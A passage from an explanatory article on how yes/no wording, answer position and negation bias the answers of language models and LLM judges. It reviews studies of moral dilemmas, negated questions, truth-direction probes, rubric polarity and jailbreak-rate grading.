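| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The equations predicted the averages well but individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming the same average bias as on the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than using the equations. The fit explains well why bias concentrates on close cases, but its usefulness for forecasting is unproven.

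### What reasoning changes

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the largest biases. The table compares each model without reasoning and at the highest setting that Huang tested:

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
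| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

Reasoning affected some kinds of bias more than others. In Sonnet 4.6, the position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while the word term didn't clearly change. GPT-5.4 mini became more biased towards "yes", and its bias was larger at the low reasoning setting (+0.19) than at the high one.

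Luna's yes/no bias stayed the same while its verdict attachment halved. Huang takes this as a warning that a simple flip test can miss an improvement. But Luna often didn't reason when it had the option. At the high setting, it produced no reasoning on 62% of the yes/no questions, compared with 21% of the questions with letters. This may partly explain why its yes/no bias didn't change.

Other models also reasoned less than their settings suggested. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests and Sonnet 5 on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. An evaluator who reports only the setting may therefore be comparing two models that aren't reasoning.

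### Letting the model answer in its own words

If fixed answer options cause the bias, an evaluator can try removing them. Huang asked models to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Two language models from different families then separately classified each response as one of the two courses of action or as no clear commitment.

This produced 23,035 responses from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both transcribers found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response made a decision, not which decision it made. The transcribers are language models choosing between fixed labels, so they could have shared the biases of the models under test. To check this, Huang swapped the order of their options in 2,257 cases and changed their labels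 in 1,123, and neither change reversed a decision. Transcribing an existing decision seems to be much easier than making one.

The boundary between a decision and an evasive answer was less clear. Huang checked 120 cases by hand, chosen to include many difficult ones. Huang's judgments about whether the model had made a decision matched one transcriber's 88% of the time and the other's 78% of the time.

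The transcribed decisions also correlated well with the ratings, at 0.87 across dilemmas in the median configuration, and the balanced yes/no answers did equally well. But a constant shift wouldn't change the correlation. A model that was slightly too willing to act in every dilemma would still rank the dilemmas in the same order. The high agreement between transcribers also shows only that they read the responses the same way, not that the model would have made the same decision if the dilemma had described the options in a different order.

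The instruction also required models to decide. The 97.5% is therefore weak evidence that they had a settled view, because an indifferent model could have picked a course of action to comply.

### Other questions and newer models

The dilemmas are all of one kind, and the models may have seen some of them in training. A bias that appears when a model weighs a rule against lives saved could be smaller when it checks a date or a sum, because it is more likely to be certain of the answer. The fit is consistent with this, since it predicts the largest bias on close calls. The share of close calls in an evaluation will depend on its subject.

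The small number of dilemmas also limits precision. Each comparison covers at most 18, and the one for Sonnet 4.5 with letters covers only 11 because so many of its answers were unusable. The more than a million requests add little precision because most of them repeat the same stories in other forms. In Huang's simulations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. The large effects are many times bigger than the uncertainty, but values within a few hundredths of zero could easily have the wrong sign.

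A model's biases can change under the same model name. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 on matching questions with reasoning off. Its overall bias between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model behind a given identifier doesn't change, but the software that serves it can. Huang couldn't determine the cause.

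The ten models don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4. Results from their predecessors are a poor guide to their behavior, because Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differ from one another in the size and direction of their bias.

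## Misreading the negation or preferring an answer

A model that gives the same answer to both questions in a flip pair may understand both but prefer one answer, or it may have missed the negation. Negation blindness means answering the negated question as if the negation were absent, for example by treating "Is this text non-toxic?" as "Is this text toxic?"

The two problems need different treatment. If a judge understands both questions but says "no" too often, averaging its verdicts over the two wordings cancels much of the error. If the judge ignores the negation, the average is useless, even though its affirmative answers might have been fine on their own. For example, if it calls 30% of texts toxic under the affirmative wording, it will appear to call 70% toxic under the negated one, and the average will be 50% whatever the texts contain.

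### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a judge ignores "not" completely and says "yes" to a share *a* of the affirmative questions. It will say "yes" about the same items under the negated wording, which gives:

yes/yes share = a

no/no share = 1 − a

inconsistency rate = 100%

lean = a − 50%

The judge's apparent lean towards "yes" or "no" depends entirely on which items are in the test. If the judge accepts 24% of the affirmative questions, it will seem to lean towards "no" by 26 points, while on a test where it accepts 76%, it will seem to lean towards "yes" by the same amount.

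A judge that understands the negation but prefers "no" still answers correctly when a text is obviously toxic. It says "yes, it is toxic" and "no, it is not non-toxic". The preference only matters when the judge is unsure, and then it produces no/no pairs but hardly any yes/yes pairs. Huang's models showed this pattern in the moral dilemmas, since they contradicted themselves when they were unsure and rarely when they strongly favored one side.

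Average answers can't distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows three judges that each answer "yes" to 24 of 100 affirmative questions and 24 of 100 negated ones. The third answers at random, with a 24% chance of "yes" each time.

| Answers (affirmative / negated) | Blind to "not" | Prefers "no" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| no / yes | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| yes / yes | 24 | 0 | 6 |
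| no / no | 76 | 52 | 58 |

All three judges have a lean of −26 points, but the blind judge contradicts itself on every item, while the one that prefers "no" does so on about half. An evaluator who has only the two averages can't tell which judge produced them.

An item-level test can distinguish misreading the negation from preferring an answer. The evaluator picks some items where the right answer to the affirmative wording is clearly "yes" and some where it is clearly "no", then asks about each in both wordings. A judge that ignores the negation will answer yes/yes on the first group and no/no on the second, while a judge with a moderate preference will give opposite answers to the two wordings on nearly all items. The first group is needed because a judge with a very strong preference for "no" would also answer no/no on the second.

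The comparison also works without clear-cut items if the evaluator has several answers per item. A judge that misses the negation will answer "yes" to each item about equally often under both wordings. If the judge understands the negation, the items that get the most yeses under one wording will get the fewest under the other.

### Should and should not

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun interpret a pair of averages much like those in the table as negation blindness. They gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas, each with a proposal such as "They should rob the store" or "They should not rob the store". The models had to agree or disagree before giving their reasons. Two more versions changed more than polarity because they added a goal and a condition, as in "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store". With 30 samples per version,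 they collected about 27,000 decisions.

They put the answers on one scale by reversing the answers to negated proposals. Agreeing that someone should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that they should not. The Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the versions. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-4 mini. Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it.

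For the two simple versions alone, the index is easy to relate to the lean. If p0 is the share of "agree" answers to "should" and p1 the share for "should not", the two endorsement rates are p0 and 1 − p1, and:

index = |p0 − (1 − p1)| = |p0 + p1 − 1|

Elkins and Chun also report this quantity with its sign, p0 + p1 − 1, which is twice the lean. It was −0.54 for the four small open models, −0.08 for the US commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. They take the −0.54 as evidence of negation blindness, because the small models agreed with both proposals at similarly low rates. But the score is calculated from the two averages, so it can't distinguish blindness from a preference for "disagree".

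Undoing the normalization makes the results easier to read:

| Dilemma | Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | Small open | 24% | 23% | −27 |
| All 14 | US commercial | 25% | 66% | −4 |
| All 14 | Chinese | 37% | 79% | +8 |
| Robbery | Small open | 52% | 0% | −24 |
| Robbery | US commercial | 40% | 2% | −29 |
| Robbery | Chinese | 25% | 59% | −8 |
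| Soldier | Small open | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Soldier | US commercial | 50% | 12% | −19 |
| Soldier | Chinese | 48% | 75% | +12 |

In the soldier dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably contains both terrorists and civilians. Elkins and Chun report that the small open models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both simple versions, and conclude that the models ignored the negation. By their own normalization, the figures mean the opposite. The models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not, which is perfectly consistent. If they had ignored the "not", they would have agreed with both proposals, and the normalized rates would have been 100% and 0%. (This assumes that the soldier figures are normalized, as the paper states for all its case studies.)

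The robbery figures don't fit complete blindness either. The small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time. Blind models would also have agreed with "should not rob" about 52% of the time, but the small models never agreed with it. A preference for "disagree" fits both dilemmas better. It has no effect on the soldier dilemma, where the models' answers were unanimous, but a large effect on the robbery, where they were split. But these are only two of the 14 dilemmas, and the small models could still have missed the negation in some of the others.

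A fixed preference for one answer doesn't explain the commercial models' responses. They mostly leaned towards "disagree" on the robbery, but in the medical dilemmas they agreed with 41% of the "should" proposals and 93% of the "should not" ones, a lean of 17 points towards "agree". Something about the dilemmas must also have affected which answer the models favored.

### Comparing the answers with the reasons

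The binary scoring counts every rejection of "should not" as support for the action. To check this, two people read 198 of the responses, including the reasons given, and sorted them into five categories: supporting the action, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, being uncertain, and refusing to answer. The binary scoring had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, and the readers disagreed on 39 of them (38%). They confirmed all nine endorsements under the plain "should" wording, but 31 of 57 under the compound negation.

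Only one of the 198 responses called the action permissible but not required, so the possibility that "should" and "should not" are both false explains little of the overcount. Most of it came from 25 responses that argued against the action, typically after disagreeing with a "should not" proposal. A model would do this if it missed the "not", rejected what it read as a proposal to act, and then explained its actual view.

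A preference for "disagree" would produce the same mismatch, because the models had to answer before writing their reasons. It should also produce some mismatches on affirmative proposals, where a model would disagree and then argue in favor. The decision and the reasons conflicted less often on affirmative proposals, in 6% of responses compared with 15% for negated ones. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the small models supported few of the actions, so such mismatches would have been rare even with this preference.

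After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not" really supported the action. These figures pool all the models, so they could hide larger differences in individual models. They still suggest that the models' reasons were much more stable than the small models' forced answers.

A language model couldn't replace the human coders. GPT-4o mini matched their labels for 81% of the responses but never used the abstention categories. Only 24 responses were in the last three categories, so a judge that ignored them could still have matched up to 88% of the human labels. GPT-5 mini labeled every response as support or opposition. An evaluator who relies on such a judge will miss the cases where a model said "disagree" twice to avoid taking a side.

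### Repeating the answer after "not"

Open-ended questions offer a cleaner test of blindness because there is no "yes" or "no" to prefer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and the negations used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A model that answered "Madrid" to the first question could correctly name any other city for the second. The table shows how often each model repeated its first answer instead, among the questions it had first answered correctly.

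| Model | Repeated its answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

(The figures for Llama and OLMo leave out the two image benchmarks, so they aren't fully comparable with the rest.)

On average, the six open models were more likely to give the same answer to the negated question when they were more confident in their original answer. A preference for one answer word would have the opposite effect, since it matters most when the model is unsure. Always missing the "not" doesn't explain the pattern either, because a model that did so would repeat its answer regardless of confidence.

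The model may repeat "Madrid" because the negation affects its answer too weakly. Let x be how strongly the model favors "Madrid" over the best alternative, and d be how much the word "not" reduces that advantage. The model repeats "Madrid" whenever x is greater than d. A model that ignores the negation has a d of zero, while a model with a modest d will change the answers it favors weakly and repeat those it favors strongly.

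Yoon and colleagues found evidence for this inside the models. In Gemma 3 12B, one of the attention heads that retrieve the original answer reduced its attention to the relevant words, such as "Spain", from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer. When the model repeated its original answer, attention fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons made the model change its answer in about 41% of these cases.

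They also found that, under negation, models tend to fall back on a preferred answer of the right kind, such as "Paris" for a capital, rather than on "yes" or "no". This usually helps, but not when the question is "What is not the capital of France?" Before any extra training, Gemma changed its answer 53% of the time when its preferred answer differed from the original answer and 34% when they were the same. Some failures that look like blindness to negation are therefore partly due to a preferred answer.

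Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues used questions from one benchmark to train Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction when it was more confident. On the other five benchmarks, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 87%, so the result isn't strong evidence for their diagnosis. But ordinary fine-tuning made the model rely on a much smaller set of alternatives.

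These repetition rates probably overstate how often models misread ordinary negated questions. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may assume the user made a mistake. The questions were checked for grammar and clarity, but deliberately not for whether anyone would ask them.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found that models respond to negation, but often too weakly to favor the right answer. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences and compared the probabilities of two possible endings. The models preferred the right ending for 92% to 97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird." Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction.

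They attribute the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes "bird" because it goes with "fly", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Cutting these layers off from the rest of the sentence raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best cutoff for each model on the same data.

The same question came up with much older models. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze argued that models such as BERT didn't learn enough about negation from pretraining. According to Zhou and colleagues, later researchers found that some of these models did respond to negation when given enough context.

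### Truth and polarity inside the model

Each layer of a model represents text as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these activations whether a statement is true. Some probes worked well on affirmative statements but failed when the researchers inserted "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities, and added negated versions. They then approximated the activations as:

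activation = topic average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, is a direction in activation space that points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also in that space, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way, from true to false, when the statement is negated.

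| Statement | τ | p | τ × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is positive whenever the statement mentions the right country, with or without "not". So t_P corresponds to the answer of a reader who ignores negation, while t_G corresponds to the correct answer. In Llama 3 8B, classifying by t_G was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, but classifying by t_P got almost every negated statement wrong.

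The formula also accounts for the failed probes. In affirmative statements, truth moves the activations along t_G + t_P, so that is the direction a probe learns. In negated statements, truth moves them along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates true from false negated statements therefore depends on:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe is guessing. If t_P is stronger, the probe tends to get negated statements backwards.

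Later work suggests that the balance between t_P and t_G changes across the model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%, and a probe trained on affirmative statements labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for more of the variation than t_P, and the probe worked on both kinds of statement. The model seems to represent whether Paris is in France first, and to account for the "not" in later layers.

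This is good evidence that models can represent the truth of a simple negated fact, but weaker evidence that they can do so for the questions evaluators ask. Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" changed the directions considerably, and that probes trained on simple facts failed on harder counting tasks. Finding the information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

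Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested whether models use negation by giving them a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asking whether "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or was impossible to determine. With two irrelevant statements added, Qwen3 8B was right 99% of the time and Phi-4 mini 89%. The researchers then located the part of the activations that seemed to encode the claim's polarity and replaced it with the same part from another prompt. Even in the hardest control condition, the answer changed as predicted in 88% of cases for Qwen and 77% for Phi. The researchers chose these two models because both had passed the initial tests, so other models may handle negation less well.

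Phi-4 mini is also one of the four small models that Elkins and Chun describe as blind to negation, and it tied for the highest score on their index. It can usually tell "did" from "did not", so its similar answers to "should" and "should not" probably don't come from a general inability to process "not". It could still overlook the word in a longer prompt about a harder question.

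## LLM judges asked about a fault or about its absence

Evaluators mostly want a judge to decide whether something is wrong with a text. Hwang and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges on questions of this kind, using both an affirmative and a negated wording for every item.

The judges were four OpenAI models, four LLaMA models from Meta and six versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The test had 3,300 items, including 300 from JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get a model to help with something prohibited.

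| Task | Items | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
| Jailbreak | 300 | Did the response provide actionable guidance? | Did the response avoid actionable guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

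(The questions are slightly shortened.) Each prompt told the judge to think step by step, then give a one-sentence rationale and answer "Yes" or "No".

The next table gives the inconsistency rate for each task, the plain average of the four, and the lean over all items.

| Judge | Truthfulness (%) | Jailbreak (%) | Toxicity (%) | Grammar (%) | Average (%) | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
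| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 | +1.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16.7 | −2.9 |
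| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. The three smallest judges did so on about half the items or more, and the best judges on about one in 17.

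### How much is noise or ordinary rewording

Random variation explains little of GPT-5-mini's 5.7% inconsistency rate, which is about seven times the 0.8% disagreement Hwang and colleagues found when they repeated identical prompts. But they measured this baseline for only one judge, and other judging tasks can be much noisier.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, 2.8% still differed for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The responses were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between trials, so some of these changes may reflect position bias. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline rate of changed verdicts from the same judge, task and items.

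Repeating a prompt also can't show how much rewording alone would change a judge's answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by rewording questions without changing their polarity. In their factuality task, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points more than repetition did, on average across 25 judges. This is about equal to GPT-5-mini's whole inconsistency rate, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for much of that rate.

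The two experiments shared one judge, LLaMA 3.3 70B, and both drew their factual items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge changed its verdict on 4.8% of items when the polarity stayed the same and contradicted itself on 15.5% when the question became negative. The experiments used different items and prompts, but the comparison suggests that negation itself affected this judge's verdicts.

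### Which way the judges lean

Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLaMA models tend to agree and OpenAI's models tend to reject. The models within each family lean the same way, but most of the leans are small. Averaged over all the items, GPT-5's lean of −1.4 points would put the totals from the two wordings 2.8 points apart. Still, the published rates imply that when GPT-5 contradicted itself, it answered no to both wordings far more often (about 124 pairs) than yes to both (about 32).

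A new model's family is a poor predictor of its lean. The Qwen models leaned in both directions. Four LLaMA models don't provide four independent pieces of evidence, because related models share much of their training. The size of the lean also depends on the question. LLaMA 3.3 70B leaned towards "yes" by 2.4 points here but by about 15 in Braun's questions about contracts. Because the prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", these leans could come from the words or their positions.

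Hwang and colleagues also report that grammar and toxicity questions encourage agreement, while truthfulness and jailbreak questions encourage rejection. They calculated this by subtracting each model's overall lean from its lean on each task. For each model, the differences average zero when weighted by the number of items, so some tasks come out positive and others negative even if the model leans towards "no" on all four. A positive difference therefore means that a task drew relatively more agreement, which doesn't show that judges said "yes" too often on it.

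The median judge's rate of self-contradiction was higher for truthfulness (13.7%) and jailbreaks (11.3%) than for grammar (6.7%) and toxicity (5.6%). Hwang and colleagues suggest that the subject matter and its risks affect how judges respond to the wording. The form of the negation could also explain the difference. The truthfulness question used a separate "not", which can make "no" ambiguous, and the jailbreak question used "avoid", which isn't a clean opposite of "provide". The other two questions used the prefixes "non-" and "in-". Trying several forms of negation on the same task would show which explanation is right.

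### What a small lean can hide

For LLaMA 3.2 1B, the two kinds of contradiction nearly cancelled out. The published figures imply roughly 1,050 yes/yes pairs and 1,040 no/no pairs, more than a judge would produce by tossing a coin.

The totals are consistent with at least two very different judges. One ignores negation and accepts about half of the items in every task. The other answers "yes" to nearly every grammar question and "no" to most questions in the other tasks. The model gave contradictory answers on about 915 grammar items and 1,175 others, so the second pattern could also produce an overall lean near zero. In that case, an evaluator who used the model only to check grammar would see a very large lean toward "yes" that the average over tasks does not show.

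Qwen 2.5 14B has the opposite problem, because one task dominates its average. It contradicted itself on 4.3% of grammar items but on 70.9% of toxicity items, where the 7B and 32B versions had rates below 10%. Its overall lean is too small for all the toxicity contradictions to have gone the same way. At least 108 must have been yes/yes and at least 341 no/no. A preference for "no" would produce very few yes/yes pairs, so this judge may have answered many of the questions as if the "non-" weren't there. There may also have been a problem with that run, since the model's size doesn't explain the result.

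### Two rationales for one response

Hwang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-5 justified contradictory verdicts on the same response. In one, the response was about making a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 said that the response provided actionable guidance, citing its specific design elements. When asked whether the response avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also said "yes", saying that the description was generic and had no concrete steps.

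The other response was about stealing from a charity. When first asked whether the response provided actionable guidance, GPT-5 answered no because the response was too vague. When asked instead whether the response avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also answered no, because setting up a fake charity and soliciting donations on social media was a specific tactic.

These cases differ from the error that Han and Kim found, where a judge described the evidence correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. Here, each verdict follows from its rationale, so GPT-5 seems to have processed the negation correctly but assessed the response differently. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as rationalization after the fact, but both responses may instead have been borderline, with the wording changing how much detail GPT-5 required. Two selected examples aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but they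 show that reading a rationale may not reveal a problem, since each of the four rationales is plausible when read on its own.

### What this does to a jailbreak rate

GPT-5 gave inconsistent answers on 32 of the 300 jailbreak items, a rate of 10.67%. Developers often report the share of attacks that succeed, and the choice of wording can change that share by up to 10.67 percentage points. When GPT-5 answers yes to both questions, the item counts as a successful attack under the "provide" wording and a failed one under the "avoid" wording. When it answers no to both, the item counts as a failed attack under "provide" and a successful one under "avoid".

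For illustration, suppose that the judge consistently counts 100 attacks as successful and 168 as failed. The reported success rate then depends on how the other 32 split:

| Contradictory items | "Provide" wording | "Avoid" wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 yes/yes | 44.0% | 33.3% | 10.7 |
| 16 yes/yes, 16 no/no | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0 |
| 7 yes/yes, 25 no/no | 35.7% | 41.7% | 6.0 |
| 32 no/no | 33.3% | 44.0% | 10.7 |

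Hwang and colleagues don't report the split for this task. The third row assumes it matches the split in GPT-5's contradictions overall, so a gap of about six points is a reasonable guess. The maximum gap doesn't depend on how many attacks clearly succeed, so it matters most for a model that resists nearly all of them. With only three clear successes, the reported rate could be 1% under one wording and 11.7% under the other.

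Changes to a judge's prompt that have nothing to do with polarity can matter just as much. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to 400 harmful requests with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. It classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt, while the share for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording. Asking the negated question would therefore test only one of the ways a judge's prompt can affect a safety score.

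### Judges that accept too much

OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards "no" in these tests, but other research has found that LLM judges approve far too much of what they grade. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

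Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid items and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, less often than a judge that called everything valid, which would be right about 92.5% of the time. Catching more invalid items could also mean rejecting more valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

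Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias", but their experiment can't show whether the judges were biased towards agreeing, because it always asked for the label "valid" or "invalid" and never reversed the question. A judge that overlooks an error would answer both versions consistently, calling the feedback valid and denying that it is invalid. GPT-4o was also tested in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where it showed almost no lean, so difficulty finding errors is a plausible explanation. The prompt may also have encouraged approval, since it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example began with an item labeled "valid".

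### Rubrics and worked examples

The prompts in Hwang and colleagues' experiment were unusually bare. Real grading prompts often contain detailed criteria and examples, which could make the judge's task clearer. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their experiment as a stress test.

Polarity also matters in rubrics, because some criteria describe faults, as in *LexRubric*. A grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) gives the example "fails to give the user accurate information", which the judge should mark "false" if the response is accurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes similar instructions for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. A judge that leans towards "false" will therefore award too few points for merits and deduct too few for faults.

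A judge may fail to apply a criterion even when it is explicit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric that required a response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow "should not be overridden". The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o mini still gave the response a high rating of 4.99. The paper attributes this to leniency, and GPT-4o mini was the more generous judge in almost all the disagreements the paper examined. However, a judge that missed the "not" in the rubric would also have rated this response highly.

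Two experiments from 2026 changed the polarity of the rubric items themselves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse criteria from HealthBench, then had Qwen 2.5 7B apply the original and reversed versions to 1,000 responses each from Gemma and LLaMA. The verdict changed as it should have for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of LLaMA's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked the response as violating both versions. The resulting leans were −41 points for Gemma and −31 for LLaMA, far larger than any in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

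Those figures probably overstate the effect of polarity. Some reversed criteria may have been contraries of the originals, so that a response could violate both. For example, a response that never mentions doctors violates both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "recommends against seeing a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but don't say whether they looked for this problem. The judge was also weak enough that it would have trouble with the rubric in either polarity. When they kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the judge got both verdicts right only 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time.

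In a better-controlled test, Han and Kim wrote each of 12 rules for counselors as an affirmative sentence and a negated sentence with the same meaning, so both versions should have produced the same verdict. For example, the negated version of a rule requiring a closing summary said that the counselor "does not finish the counselor's final turn without summarizing" the discussion. Six inexpensive models applied the rules to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed ones. Their verdicts differed between the two versions in 12.1% of cases with English rubrics and 14.1% with Korean ones.

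Some of these changes may be less serious than a reversal, because the judges could also answer "not applicable". For instance, if the counselor gives no advice, a judge might mark a rule about advice as met under one sentence and not applicable under the other. The negated sentences were also double negatives, which are harder to follow than "non-toxic" or "fails to mention".

Worked examples somewhat improved agreement between judges on negated items. For each rule, Han and Kim added one conversation that satisfied it and one that violated it, and measured how well models from different companies agreed on the constructed cases. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On negated items, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with English rubrics and from 0.51 to 0.56 with Korean ones. Even with examples, agreement on the negated English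 items was lower than the 0.89 the judges reached on affirmative items without examples.

The stronger model that Han and Kim used for reference, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. On the constructed cases in Korean, its verdicts never differed between the affirmative and negated sentences with English rubrics, and differed 3.5% of the time with Korean ones. Opus 5.5 could reason before answering, while the other judges had reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the experiment can't show whether it did better because of reasoning or because of the model itself. Claude had drafted the rules and the constructed cases, which may have made them easier for another Claude model to interpret.

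## Probabilities for an event and for its negation

Probabilities can reveal an inconsistency that yes/no answers would hide. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026, and it answered 35%. In a separate chat, they asked how likely China was not to do so, and it answered 88%. Both answers imply that China probably would not do so, but the two probabilities sum to 123% instead of 100%.

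### Why the two must sum to one

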